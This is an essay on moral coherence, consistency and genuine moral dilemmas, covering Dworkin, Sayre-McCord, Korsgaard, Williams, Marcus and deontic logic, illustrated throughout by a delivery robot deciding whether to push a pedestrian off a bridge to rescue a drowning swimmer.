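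Korsgaard adds that the decision must follow a principle that holds beyond the present occasion. Someone who decided each case with no commitment about any other would be doing what Korsgaard calls particularistic willing. Korsgaard argues that this is impossible, because nothing would distinguish such a person from the series of impulses she acts on. From this argument, Korsgaard derives Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that one should act only on a maxim one can will as a universal law. On her account, a person who acts wrongly acts defectively and is less of an agent.

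In *Practical reason and the unity of agency* (2011), a critical notice of Korsgaard's book, Michael Garnett doubts both the argument against particularistic willing and her explanation of how bad action is possible. If following the moral law is part of what it is to act, it is hard to see how anyone could act and break it. Korsgaard's comparison with a house suggests that an action can be bad and still be an action. A house with a leaking roof is a bad house but still a house, and only an extreme failure leaves a heap of materials.

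A sceptic may also ask why anyone should care about being an agent. Korsgaard replies that we cannot avoid being agents, since even refusing to act is a choice. The Edinburgh dissertation reports two objections. Matthew Silverstein points out that a person can use her agency to end it, so agency is not inescapable in the way Korsgaard needs. Sharon Street argues that reasons depend on the values a person happens to hold, so someone who sets aside all her values to ask whether agency matters has no standard left for answering.

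Even if these objections fail, unity requires less than a complete and coherent theory. Korsgaard's own examples concern procedures. A jury's acquittal stands even if people later believe the defendant was guilty, and the winner of an election holds the office even if he represents the general will badly. By the same reasoning, a robot that always drew lots between r₁ and r₂ might count as acting as one agent, although it would have no reason to favour the person it saved. The dissertation objects to the jury example. If we had proof of a convicted man's innocence that was better than the proof produced at his trial, we should find a way to release him, which suggests that we judge procedures partly by their results.

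### Coherent reasons for a machine's acts

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, apply a related argument to machines. They reject the usual engineering definition of autonomy as independence from human control. A caregiver robot that is autonomous only in that sense might put its owner's cat in the microwave to prepare dinner. They count behaviour as autonomous action only if it can be explained both by physical causes and by the agent's reasons. Holding one's breath to stop hiccups meets this condition, while a mosquito's bite has only a physical explanation.

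They then argue that reasons explain an act only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are conditions of this coherence, so an autonomous machine could not act unethically. The main condition is their generalisation principle. The agent must be able to believe rationally that its reasons are consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts the same way. Someone who lies because it is convenient fails this test, since nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them. The office workers in Amsterdam who lied to the Nazi police about Anne Frank's family pass it. The workers wanted only to avoid tipping off the police, and lying would have achieved this even if the police had believed nobody.

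The test is useless if the agent can choose how to describe its reasons. Hooker and Kim imagine a self-driving ambulance whose designer wants to use the siren to save time on non-emergency trips. The designer writes a separate instruction for each route and each hour of the day. Each instruction passes the test on its own because it applies too rarely to change how other drivers behave. But the designer's real reason is to save time, and if every ambulance used its siren for that reason, drivers would ignore sirens. The designer must therefore test the general rule behind the instructions. Testing the general rule also helps with Dworkin's worry about officials, since a narrow enough rule can make any favour look principled.

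Another of their principles, that an agent must not choose a plan it is rationally constrained to believe interferes with another agent's plan, matters more on the bridge. Pushing somebody into the water interferes with whatever that person was doing, while waiting leaves the swimmer in a danger that the robot did not create. The principle therefore seems to favour waiting unless the person on the bridge has consented to the risk. The utilitarian robot with p = 0.3 and q = 1 would cross. Each robot could give a coherent rationale, so requiring one does not settle whether to cross or wait.

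The link between coherence and explanation is also open to doubt. "She lied because it was convenient" seems to explain a lie. Hooker and Kim have to deny this and treat the lie as mere behaviour, like a hiccup, which makes it hard to see how anyone could blame the liar. Korsgaard avoids this result because she allows for defective actions. Hooker and Kim also say they can't fully defend the idea of two explanations, and they ask readers to judge it by what follows from it.

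They do not claim that anyone can or should build a machine that is autonomous in their sense. Until someone does, they would apply the ethical principles to the designers. Their argument also concerns the reasons for one action at a time, so a robot could have a coherent reason for waiting at the bridge even if its theory left many other moral questions open.

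## The case for a consistent theory that leaves questions open

Sayre-McCord agrees with Dworkin that people should act on principle, and he accepts that the correct moral theory is coherent. But he denies that anyone should insist on having a coherent theory now. A theory that answers every moral question will almost certainly get some wrong, while one that leaves some open might contain no mistakes. He therefore treats the coherence of a present-day theory as overwhelming evidence that it is false.

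### The consistency model

Sayre-McCord recommends what he calls the consistency model in place of Dworkin's constructive model. The agent begins with its moral convictions and looks for principles that support them. If two principles conflict, it must abandon one, amend one or both to remove the conflict, or find a higher principle that determines which prevails. Sidgwick thought that such a conflict was "absolute proof that at least one of the formulae need qualification". On the natural model, the agent could instead conclude that morality is inconsistent.

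The robot's unranked r₁ and r₂ fail this requirement. Its designers could meet it by amending both:

r₁′: someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning ⇒ do not cross

r₂′: someone is drowning and nobody is on the bridge ⇒ cross

The two rules now never apply in the same situation. When one person is on the bridge and another is in the water, neither rule applies, so the amendment removes the conflict by leaving that case open. Sayre-McCord draws a comparison with physicists who have evidence for both the wave theory and the particle theory of light. If science followed the coherence model, they would have to adopt one theory and stick to it, although neither accounts for all the phenomena. Under the consistency model, they would only have to restrict the claims of both theories until the two were compatible.

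A drawback of the amended rules is that, in the hard case, the theory no longer treats the person on the bridge as a reason against crossing, or the swimmer as a reason for it. The designers could instead count both facts as reasons in every case, and admit that they do not know which prevails when both are present. This is closer to Sayre-McCord's view. He expects a consistent theory to contain several important principles, with arguments for giving them more or less specific weights. If the principles are consistent, some further principle would settle the weights, but the agent may not know it yet.

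### An ideal to aim at and a condition on acting

Sayre-McCord explains what coherence is good for by imagining an Ideal Theorist with superhuman faculties, who constructs the best coherent justification for a community's practices and principles. He sketches an account of morality, called conventional objectivism, in which the Ideal Theorist's theory is the standard of right and wrong for that community. Different communities may have different standards, but a whole community can still be mistaken about its own. Real people cannot produce that theory, but they can aim at it and reject any proposal they know to be incompatible with it.

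Coherence is then a "regulative ideal", which Sayre-McCord contrasts with an "operative constraint" that a theory must satisfy before anyone may act on it. Dworkin's doctrine of responsibility can be read as supporting either. On the strong reading, people may act only on judgements they can already fit into a coherent theory. On the weak reading, they may act on judgements that could in principle be part of one, even if nobody has worked it out. The weak reading still requires the principles behind a decision to be consistent, because no inconsistent set of principles could be part of a coherent theory.

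The difference between the strong and weak readings matters most when the available coherent theories are bad. Sayre-McCord presumes that defenders of the strong reading would then have to say that nobody can act justifiably. On the weak reading, a passer-by who sees the swimmer can justifiably throw a rope without first finding a better theory.

### The argument against requiring coherence

Sayre-McCord's argument has two premises. The premise of imperfection holds that any moral theory we develop will fall short of the fully correct one. The incompatibility premise holds that any two different coherent theories of the same subject are incompatible. Let Tx mean that x is the fully correct moral theory, Wy that y is a theory we develop, Cy that y is coherent, and Ixy that x and y are incompatible. The argument is then:

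1. ∀x∀y [(Tx ∧ Wy ∧ Cy) → x ≠ y]
2. ∀x∀y [(Cx ∧ Cy ∧ x ≠ y) → Ixy]
3. Therefore, ∀x∀y [(Tx ∧ Cx ∧ Wy ∧ Cy) → Ixy]

Suppose that the correct theory is coherent, and take any coherent theory that people have developed. The two theories are not identical, by line 1, so they are incompatible, by line 2. This implicitly restricts the symbols to theories that cover the same subject. Without that restriction, line 2 would make a coherent theory of promising incompatible with a coherent theory of punishment.

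The incompatibility premise depends on what makes two theories the same. Sayre-McCord counts them as identical only if they justify and require the same actions for the same reasons. If Bentham's utilitarianism and Rawls's theory of justice happened to recommend the same acts, they would still be different theories. Reasons matter because a moral theory has to supply good ones. A judge who takes a bribe to convict someone has not acted well, even if the accused is guilty.

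Two coherent theories of the same subject are both complete, so they answer the same questions. If they differ, they must disagree about an answer or the reason for it. A theory with gaps may fall short of the correct theory only by leaving things out, while everything it contains is right. An inconsistent theory is worse than either, because its directives conflict and adding the correct theory cannot remove the conflict.

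Sayre-McCord overstates one step when he says that two different coherent theories, if combined, would generate conflicting directives in at least some conceivable circumstances. Suppose the correct theory requires the robot to cross, and the designers' theory permits it either to cross or to wait. A robot that crosses complies with both. The theories still contradict each other about whether waiting is permissible, and this incompatibility, though mild, is enough for the argument.

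### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that each answer a theory gives has a 0.95 probability of being right, independently of the others. A theory that answers 50 questions is wholly right with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.08. A theory that answers 10 of them is wholly right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The shorter theory is much more likely to be free of mistakes, but it gives no reason for a choice on the other 40 questions.

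The assumption of independence is doubtful for a coherent theory, because its answers come from connected principles. If the answers were either all right or all wrong, both theories would have a 0.95 chance of being wholly right, and leaving questions open would gain nothing. Real theories probably fall between full independence and this extreme, since a mistaken first principle may give the right answer in ordinary cases and the wrong one in unusual cases, as utilitarianism would if slavery ever increased utility.

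The argument also weakens as the subject gets narrower. Sayre-McCord concedes in a footnote that the premise of imperfection can fail to apply to a justification of severely limited scope. The robot's designers have only four kinds of situation to get right, and if their chance of getting each one right is 0.95, their chance of getting all four right is about 0.81. But if they justify their verdicts by a general principle about saving lives, that principle will also apply to medicine and war, and they will be much less likely to be right about all of its consequences.

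### Fairness and the abuse of power

Dworkin could reply that officials should accept the risk of error because fairness requires a coherent theory. Sayre-McCord asks where this idea of fairness comes from. If Dworkin derived it by the coherence model, the argument is circular, and if he used some other model, that model is more fundamental. Sayre-McCord thinks ordinary intuitions about fairness do not support Dworkin either. We often expect people to justify what they do, and to do so consistently, but we hardly ever expect them to have a complete moral theory ready.

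This shows that coherence is not the basic method of moral theorising, but someone could still use the consistency model to conclude that judges, or companies with robots on public bridges, owe the public a coherent theory of what they do. Sayre-McCord doubts that fairness requires even judges to have coherent legal justifications, though he admits that in law Dworkin's argument would not be circular.

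On the abuse of power, he points out that the consistency model also requires people to support their judgements with principles. Neither model can stop a dishonest person, because both allow people to change their theories, and a self-serving change can look like an honest one. Whatever protection the coherence model offers depends on accepting a theory that is almost certainly false.

But the consistency model leaves more room for abuse in cases a theory does not settle. Patricia Marino, a later critic of systematic moral theory, faces a similar difficulty. Marino (2018) asks only for principled compromises between values and for "case consistency", which means judging similar cases alike unless they differ in a morally significant way. A review of her book, *Moral Reasoning in a Pluralistic World*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that someone could sincerely hold that a lie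 told on Tuesday differs morally from one told on Wednesday. If that person applied the distinction consistently, Marino's standard would not show that it was arbitrary. A systematic theory might, because the distinction would fit badly with the person's other commitments.

Marino answers that any account that starts from convictions must assume something about which differences matter, and that people who have to argue for their distinctions will rarely base them on the day of the week. But the owner of a delivery robot could base a distinction on something less absurd, such as the urgency of the package. Sayre-McCord's model requires principles to be plausible as well as consistent, so it could rule out the crudest excuses, though people will disagree about which principles are plausible.

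### Mistakes and silence

People may be right to act on a coherent theory even if every such theory contains a mistake. In the illustration, the theory that answers all 50 questions gets 47.5 right on average. If an agent with the shorter theory must act in all 50 cases and chooses at random between two acts in the 40 open ones, the agent gets 9.5 + 20 = 29.5 right on average. The longer theory is far less likely to be free of mistakes, but an agent who follows it will usually do better.

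The same point arises in a dispute about ordinary beliefs. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued that adding beliefs to a set to make it more coherent also makes it more likely to contain a falsehood. In their example, a detective has good evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness claims to have seen him two hundred miles away. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Her beliefs now fit together better, but she has one more that could be false. Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, replies that the new belief makes it more likely that Dunnit is guilty, and that we should judge beliefs one at a time. If our aim were to avoid all falsehood, we would do best to believe almost nothing.

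Sayre-McCord, too, judges theories as wholes. But the swimmer's family will care whether the robot's theory is right about the bridge case, not whether it is also wrong about inheritance.

He can answer that the agent with an open theory need not choose at random, since it still has reasons and often arguments about how much weight they have in the particular case. The longer theory's answers to hard questions may also be worse than 0.95 suggests, because the coherence model forces people to answer those questions before they understand them. Suppose that forced answers to the 40 hard questions are right 60 per cent of the time and case-by-case judgements 80 per cent. The agent with the open theory would then get 32 right, and the agent with the longer theory 24. Which figures are closer to the truth depends on whether working out a system improves people's judgement in hard cases or distorts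 it, and Sayre-McCord's argument does not settle that.

He also considers a defence of coherence that doesn't depend on truth. People can have good reasons for a belief that turns out to be false, so perhaps a coherent justification gives them good reasons even if their theory is mistaken. He replies that a justification is acceptable only if we have no independent grounds for thinking it wrong, and that the coherent theories we have are "patently inadequate to the complexities of moral life". But we can know that a theory is wrong somewhere without having grounds to doubt a particular verdict, just as an author can believe every sentence of a long book and still expect the book to contain an error.

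In a later paper, *Coherentist Epistemology and Moral Theory*, Sayre-McCord (1996) defends the view that a person's moral beliefs are justified to the extent that they cohere with everything else she believes. Coherence here comes in degrees and depends on how well her beliefs support one another as evidence. It measures her evidence but does not add to it. Someone may therefore recognise that a utilitarian's outlook is more coherent than her own and still justifiably reject it, if her other beliefs count against it, such as her belief that willful murder is always wrong. Sayre-McCord also goes further than the consistency model of 1985 in doubting that people have a moral responsibility always to act on principle. People often seem justified in what they do even when they cannot identify a clear set of principles behind it.

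### Whether there is a correct theory to miss

The argument assumes that there is a correct theory and that ours could be incompatible with it. A constructivist, who thinks people build moral principles rather than discover them, might deny this. Rawls wrote that "the idea of approximating the moral truth has no place in a constructivist doctrine". In his procedure, imaginary parties in an "original position" choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. Their choice doesn't have to match any earlier principles of justice.

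Sayre-McCord replies that Rawls has confused the parties with the theorist. The parties' choice sets the standard, but a philosopher who claims to know what they would choose can be wrong about it. A robot that learns its norms from a judge's corrections can make the same mistake. Even if the judge's considered verdicts alone determine what is right, the robot may expect her to favour waiting when she would in fact tell it to cross.

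A more radical constructivist could say that no objective standard exists, not even one set by a hypothetical choice or by the practices of a community. A coherent theory would then have no standard to conflict with. People might still want coherence as protection against arbitrariness, or because they find it elegant. Sayre-McCord objects that this reduces moral theory to "mere rationalization", meaning that the theory would make people's convictions look justified without being about anything. He admits that this objection is not conclusive.

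The charge fits a company that waits until its robot has pushed somebody and then looks for coherent principles that permit the push, since the theory is then only an excuse. It fits less well if the company publishes the theory beforehand and keeps to it, because the theory can then forbid things the company would like to do. The radical constructivist can therefore answer Sayre-McCord's argument, but cannot describe a change from one coherent theory to another as a step closer to the truth.

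### What the robot may do when its theory is silent

On Sayre-McCord's view, the robot may act in the hard case if it has a plausible argument about that case, even though its theory contains no general ranking. Suppose again that the person it pushes would die with probability 0.3, and that the swimmer will certainly die if it waits. The robot could cross because the swimmer is in much greater danger. The utilitarian robot would cross too, but its principle would also oblige it to cross if the probabilities were 0.49 for the person pushed and 0.50 for the swimmer. A robot with an open theory can treat the large difference as decisive without settling what to do when the difference is small.

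The agent still has to act when the difference is narrow. The sensible choice may depend on whether a right answer exists but is unknown or there is no settled answer, a distinction Williams draws in *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017). Sayre-McCord's argument assumes that a complete correct theory exists, so for him the gap in the agent's theory comes from ignorance.

MacAskill (2014), in *Normative uncertainty*, proposes that people who are unsure which moral view is right should maximise expected choiceworthiness, much as they would maximise expected value when unsure of the facts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the designers give a probability of 0.6 to the view that not pushing comes first and 0.4 to the view that rescuing does. They rate the wrongness of a wrongful push at 10 and of a wrongful failure to rescue at 20. The expected wrong is 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the robot crosses and 0.4 ×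 20 = 8 if it waits. Under this rule the robot should cross, even though the designers think waiting is more likely to be right.

This gives the robot a decision procedure without adding to its theory the claim that crossing is right. But the designers must be able to defend the sizes 10 and 20 on a scale that both moral views share. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, thinks the search for such a theory is doomed. One of his reasons is that people can in principle discover moral facts by thinking, but cannot discover some ordinary facts at all. That seems a fair complaint against designers who had months to consider the bridge, but it is little help to a robot that has a few minutes to decide.

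If there is no settled answer, an arbitrary choice is easier to defend. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, holds that a rational agent must then choose capriciously, but the choice constrains what it does later. A robot that followed this rule could draw lots the first time and would then have to decide later cases in line with the result. *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* objects to Williams's theory and denies that rationality includes any essentially diachronic norms, which tie what an agent should do now to what it did before. Even if that is correct, people who use the bridge might reasonably ask the robot to keep to its earlier choice so that they can predict what it will do.

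The robot could also ask a person, as two works on software agents recommend for ordinary tasks in which information is missing. According to *Designing for Doubt* (2026), an agent that cannot confirm a fact it needs should make one limited check and hand the task over if the check fails. The scoring rules in *AgentAbstain* (2026) do not count an agent as having held back if it acts first and warns afterwards. The bridge robot could check whether the person in its way is able to step aside, and then call an operator. But the operator may have no better answer than the designers had, and until she replies the robot is waiting, which is one of the two acts in dispute.

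## The case for keeping norms that conflict

Dworkin and Sayre-McCord both treat a conflict between norms as a fault the agent has to repair. Other philosophers think some conflicts are real, and that a theory which removes them misstates the agent's reasons. On their view, if "do not push" and "rescue the drowning" both apply on the bridge, the designers should keep both norms and admit that the robot faces a genuine moral dilemma, in which it will breach a duty whatever it does.

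As a general policy, Thomas Nagel trusts "pluralistic discord over systematic harmony", a phrase Sayre-McCord quotes. That puts him on the side of Dworkin's natural model. But this is only a preference, and someone who trusts systems more than intuitions has no reason to share it.

### The duty that remains

In "Ethical Consistency", first published in 1965 and reprinted in *Problems of the Self*, Bernard Williams asks whether a conflict of duties is more like a conflict of beliefs or a conflict of desires.

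Suppose someone believes that a certain man became a minister in October 1964 and that the man is a Conservative. When he learns that no one who became a minister that month was a Conservative, at least one of the beliefs weakens, and he stops holding whichever one he decides is false. Conflicts between desires are different. A thirsty, lazy man may want to stay in his chair and also want a drink from across the room. Finding that he cannot have both weakens neither desire, and he may later regret not satisfying the one he gives up.

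Bernard Williams thinks duties conflict in the way desires do. An agent with two conflicting duties tries to act for the best while acknowledging both, rather than looking for a false one to discard. Afterwards she may regret what she left undone, even if she is sure she chose rightly, and she may try to make it up to the people whose claim she neglected. Philosophers call what is left over from the unmet duty a moral remainder, or moral residue. Williams's extreme example is Agamemnon, who killed his daughter for the sake of the Greek expedition to Troy. Agamemnon might accept every argument about his responsibilities as a commander and still lie awake, "not because of a doubt, but because of a certainty".

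R. M. Hare held that an agent whose principles conflict must modify one of them. Bernard Williams objects that, on this view, the agent could regret only that her principles had been too simple, and the same situation would never trouble her again. For instance, a robot that followed the amended rule r₁′ could push one person after another to reach swimmers without ever breaching a duty.

Bernard Williams also criticises W. D. Ross, who thought conflicting duties are only prima facie, meaning that each is a claim that becomes an actual duty if nothing outweighs it. Williams can't see how a claim that fails to become a duty could keep any influence afterwards. This objection is less convincing than the one against Hare, because a reason can be outweighed by a stronger one and still count, as the promise to meet a friend for dinner does in Knoks and Slavkovik's example.

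### Marcus's definition of consistency

A theory that keeps such conflicts looks inconsistent. Ruth Barcan Marcus denied that it is in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). By her definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* quotes, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises. This is much weaker than Sayre-McCord's definition:

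- Marcus: in at least one possible world, the rules never conflict.
- Sayre-McCord: in no possible world do the rules ever conflict.

The robot's norms pass Marcus's test because they could all be followed if the bridge were wide and nobody fell in, but they fail Sayre-McCord's because they conflict when the bridge is narrow. A set of rules fails both tests only if no circumstances would let someone follow all of them. Bernard Williams gives an example of such a set: a man thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting.

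Marcus's definition answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't help an agent who has to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if he commits perjury. She could easily fulfil both duties in a world of honest clients, but knowing this would not help her. The entry suggests that philosophers who wanted to exclude dilemmas, such as Kant and Mill, cared about guidance as well as consistency. A theory can fail to guide an agent by recommending incompatible acts, as it does in a dilemma, or by recommending nothing, as Sayre-McCord's open theory sometimes does.

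Marcus argued that because moral conflicts are real and depend on circumstances people can partly control, people have a second-order duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that their other duties conflict less often. For example, a person can avoid making promises that are likely to clash, and a town can put railings on its bridge. Railings do not help a theory pass Sayre-McCord's test, but in Marcus's view the conflict gives people a reason to build them.

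Williams describes a similar lesson, "that I ought not to get into situations of this kind", and points out that an agent who draws it assumes both duties really apply in those situations. He adds that conflicts will still occur, because not all of them are the agent's own doing, and that the agent may not avoid them through indifference. People can have fewer conflicts of belief by staying ignorant, and fewer conflicts of desire by wanting less, but they are not free to ignore a moral claim. The robot's owner therefore couldn't satisfy Marcus's duty by removing the camera that lets the robot see swimmers.

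Someone who denies that moral dilemmas exist can also accept a duty to build railings, simply because people may drown without them. So the second-order duty fits Marcus's view well, but it does not show that the view is true.

### From a conflict to a contradiction

The norms are consistent by Marcus's definition, but the claim that both are binding may contradict other principles about obligation. OA means that the agent ought to do A. In the bridge case, A is refraining from pushing anyone and B is rescuing the swimmer.

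1. OA.
2. OB.
3. The agent cannot do both A and B.
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B). This is the agglomeration principle.
5. Therefore O(A and B), from 1, 2 and 4.
6. If the agent ought to do something, the agent can do it. This is the principle that "ought" implies "can".
7. Therefore it is not the case that O(A and B), from 3 and 6.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. Lines 1 to 3 only describe the dilemma, so anyone who accepts that the dilemma is real has to reject line 4 or line 6.

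Even if we reject one of those lines, another pair of principles also leads to a contradiction. The inheritance principle holds that if an agent ought to do B, and doing B necessarily involves doing C, then the agent ought to do C. As things stand on the bridge, rescuing the swimmer involves pushing, so the robot ought to push, but it also ought not to push.

This is not yet a formal contradiction, because the denial of "the robot ought not to push" is "it is not the case that the robot ought not to push". It becomes one when we add the principle of deontic consistency, that no act is both obligatory and forbidden. That principle follows from two others that are hard to deny: whatever is obligatory is permissible, and an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this second argument more serious, because its principles have a better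 claim to be true by virtue of their meaning.

### How one conflict makes everything obligatory

The trouble can also spread to acts that have nothing to do with the conflict. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, warn designers of artificial agents about "normative explosion", in which a single conflict implies that everything is obligatory. The steps are short:

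1. OA and OB, so by agglomeration O(A and B).
2. A and B are impossible together, so there is no possible case in which the agent does both and fails to do X, whatever X is.
3. Doing A and B therefore necessarily involves X, in the empty sense that no case could show otherwise.
4. By inheritance, OX.

X might be throwing the package into the water, pushing a bystander off the shore, or leaving the bystander alone. A robot that reasoned this way would have a duty to do everything, so its duties could not guide its choices.

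In standard deontic logic a conflict is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. But the four steps use neither "ought implies can" nor deontic consistency, so a logician who gave up both principles to allow for dilemmas would still face the explosion.

### Which principle to give up

Kasenberg and Scheutz observe that every formal way of blocking the explosion weakens some principle that seemed self-evident. The table shows what happens when someone who accepts a dilemma drops only one principle.

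| Principle dropped | Contradiction from agglomeration and "ought implies can" | Contradiction from inheritance and deontic consistency | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomeration | Blocked | Remains | Blocked |
| "Ought implies can" | Blocked | Remains | Remains |
| Inheritance | Remains | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deontic consistency | Remains | Blocked | Remains |

A defender of dilemmas has to give up one of three pairs of principles: agglomeration and inheritance, agglomeration and deontic consistency, or inheritance and "ought implies can".

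Bernard Williams gives up agglomeration, the principle that if an agent ought to do each of two things, she ought to do both. An agent in a conflict thinks that she ought to do each, but not that she ought to do both. Agglomeration also fails for many other ways of evaluating acts. Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both, and two purchases may each be prudent although buying both would be rash. Williams takes these cases to show only that agglomeration is not self-evident for "ought", not that it is false. He also doubts the logic of the inference from "I ought to rescue" to "I ought to push", and thinks it hides the real source of the conflict, which is that two separate duties cannot both be fulfilled as things are.

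Bas van Fraassen also rejects agglomeration in its general form, in "Values and the Heart's Command" (1973). He argues against the thesis that what ought to be is exactly what is better on the whole. That thesis would rule out conflicts, since two incompatible acts cannot each be better than the other. On his account, an obligation can come from an imperative that is in force, and two imperatives may be in force even though nobody can obey both.

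Giving up agglomeration completely rules out some reasonable inferences. If the robot ought to drive slowly and ought to sound its bell, it should be able to conclude that it ought to drive slowly and sound its bell. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, defends Bernard Williams's description of moral conflict but finds his wholesale rejection of agglomeration too crude. Van Fraassen's alternative, as van der Torre and Tan describe it, is "Consistent Aggregation", which lets an agent combine two obligations only if they are compatible. The robot could then combine its obligations to drive slowly and to sound its bell, but not its obligations to cross and to stay put.

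Unfortunately, the explosion returns if the restricted rule is combined with unrestricted inheritance. Suppose the robot ought to cross and ought not to cross:

1. Crossing necessarily involves "crossing or playing music", so the robot ought to cross or play music.
2. The robot ought not to cross.
3. These two obligations are compatible, since the robot could stay put and play music. By the restricted rule, it ought to do that.
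4. Therefore it ought to play music.

Van der Torre and Tan call a problem of this kind van Fraassen's paradox. A logician who adopts the restricted rule must also weaken inheritance.

There are reasons unrelated to dilemmas for rejecting the principle that if something ought to be the case, whatever it entails ought to be the case too. Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara recount one in the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues. The medieval philosopher Stephen Langton noticed that if a man visits his sick father, the father must be sick. It does not follow that if the man ought to visit his sick father, the father ought to be sick. (Langton's own version was about what the man wills.) Similarly, a duty to rescue a drowning person shouldn't imply that somebody ought to be drowning. Such independent reasons matter because neither side gives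 the other a reason to change its mind if defenders of dilemmas reject the principle only because it rules dilemmas out, and opponents reject dilemmas only because they conflict with the principle.

The other repairs look worse. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg treat dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". This leaves the robot with a duty it cannot fulfil, to both refrain from pushing and rescue the swimmer, and still requires giving up inheritance. Another repair drops deontic consistency, but Lemmon himself remarked that a deontic logic without it would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

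Restricting agglomeration and weakening inheritance probably sacrifices the least. The designers would also have to stop stating the conflict as a duty to cross and a duty not to cross, as in r₁ and r₂, because that form directly violates deontic consistency. Bernard Williams recommends naming the underlying duties instead. Here those are "do not push" and "rescue", which do not violate deontic consistency by themselves.

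### Whether the dilemmas are real

Earl Conee and other opponents of dilemmas regard the principles in these arguments as conceptual truths, and conclude that no dilemma is genuine. They then have to explain why some situations look like dilemmas, and they usually say that the agent did something wrong earlier, that one duty overrides the other, or that the agent doesn't know which duty prevails.

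Alan Donagan accepts that people can create dilemmas for themselves by doing wrong. Someone who knowingly makes two incompatible promises will have to break one, but the dilemma results from his wrongdoing and not from a flaw in the theory that forbade it. Donagan thinks other apparent conflicts disappear once the conditions built into each moral rule are made explicit. This approach might lead us to ask whether the delivery company was wrong to send a robot over a narrow bridge full of pedestrians. Thomas Hill objects that morality also has to guide people who have already done wrong. Even if the company is at fault, somebody is now in the water and the robot needs to know what to do.

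McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, explains apparent conflicts between duties by appealing to overriding and ignorance. The duty to help an accident victim plainly overrides a promise to meet a friend for lunch. In harder cases, one duty may still override the other even though nobody can tell which, just as a historian may have evidence for two incompatible hypotheses when only one is true.

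McConnell also answers the argument from regret. Regret is appropriate whenever something good has been lost, even if the agent did no wrong, whereas remorse is appropriate only if she believes she did wrong. Defenders of dilemmas who appeal to regret have therefore not shown that the agent breached a duty, and those who appeal to remorse have assumed that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg to save his life, without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain, though she has done nothing wrong.

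Bernard Williams anticipates part of this reply. He argues that pain distresses people whatever their moral views, but someone who breaks a promise for a good reason and regrets it can only be responding to a moral thought. This seems right, but the thought need not be that he did wrong. He may think that the promise mattered and that he didn't keep it. Guilt is not a reliable sign of wrongdoing either. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful driver kills a boy whose sled slides under his car. He feels guilty although he is not at fault, and we would find it strange if he felt nothing of the kind. So the feelings people have after a conflict are compatible with both views.

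McConnell's positive argument against genuine dilemmas starts from the fact that people ask for advice before they choose and wonder afterwards whether they did the right thing. This makes sense if there is one thing they ought to do and they don't know what it is. An adviser who thought the dilemma was genuine could only tell them that they ought to do each of two incompatible things. McConnell considers the reply that people ask for advice because they cannot tell genuine dilemmas from apparent ones. He answers that defenders who say this can no longer claim to know that any particular case is a genuine dilemma.

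Bernard Williams's essay contains a better reply, based on a distinction between two uses of "ought". The question "what ought I to do?" asks for a decision, and the answer need not be a moral one. A friend might reply that you ought to go to the cinema and stop thinking about morality for a while. In a moral principle, "ought" expresses a claim on the agent. An adviser can therefore say "rescue the swimmer" without denying that the duty not to push applies.

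McConnell, however, uses OA to mean that the agent ought to do A, all things considered. He and Bernard Williams could therefore agree that the robot should cross, all things considered, but they would still disagree about whether crossing breached a binding duty.

Ignorance and overriding don't explain every case. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi guard makes Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to each child, so the duty cannot override itself, and she seems to have no further fact to discover. Opponents of dilemmas say that Sophie's duty is disjunctive, a duty to save one child or the other. That reading is natural when a passer-by can save only one of two drowning strangers. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) denies that someone who must choose among equally needy people faces a dilemma,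 provided that none of them has a particular claim on the agent's help. But each of Sophie's children has such a claim on her, and it is harder to believe that she fully meets her obligations by saving one.

### Justified and free of wrong

If the robot breaches a duty whatever it does, it may seem unable to justify any choice. This follows only if a justified act can never breach a duty. Two properties need separating:

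- An act is *justified* if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for any alternative.
- An act is *free of wrong* if it breaches no duty that applies in the situation.

Suppose the swimmer is in so much more danger than the person on the bridge that the reasons to cross outweigh the reasons to wait. Crossing is then justified, but it is not free of wrong, because the duty not to push still applies. Waiting is neither justified nor free of wrong. If the reasons were equally strong, both acts would be justified, but neither would be free of wrong. A robot that pushed someone merely to deliver a package sooner would have no justification.

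A theory that keeps both norms can thus support a choice while allowing that someone has a complaint. The owner can explain to the person who was pushed why the robot crossed, and also acknowledge that she had a claim against being pushed. Kasenberg and Scheutz want something similar from artificial agents, which they think must understand both why the conflicting norms applied and why it was right to violate one. Their robot incurs a penalty for suspending a norm, and it suspends the norm temporarily rather than deleting it.

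Opponents can reply that a theory without dilemmas also accounts for all of this. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* assumes that a wrong act is never also the right thing to do, and holds that someone may owe an apology without having done wrong. In Simon Blackburn's example, which involves no conflict of duties, a coach who rightly picks Agnes for the team may still owe Belinda some encouragement. On this view, the robot's owner should apologise and pay for the harm because an overridden duty still has weight.

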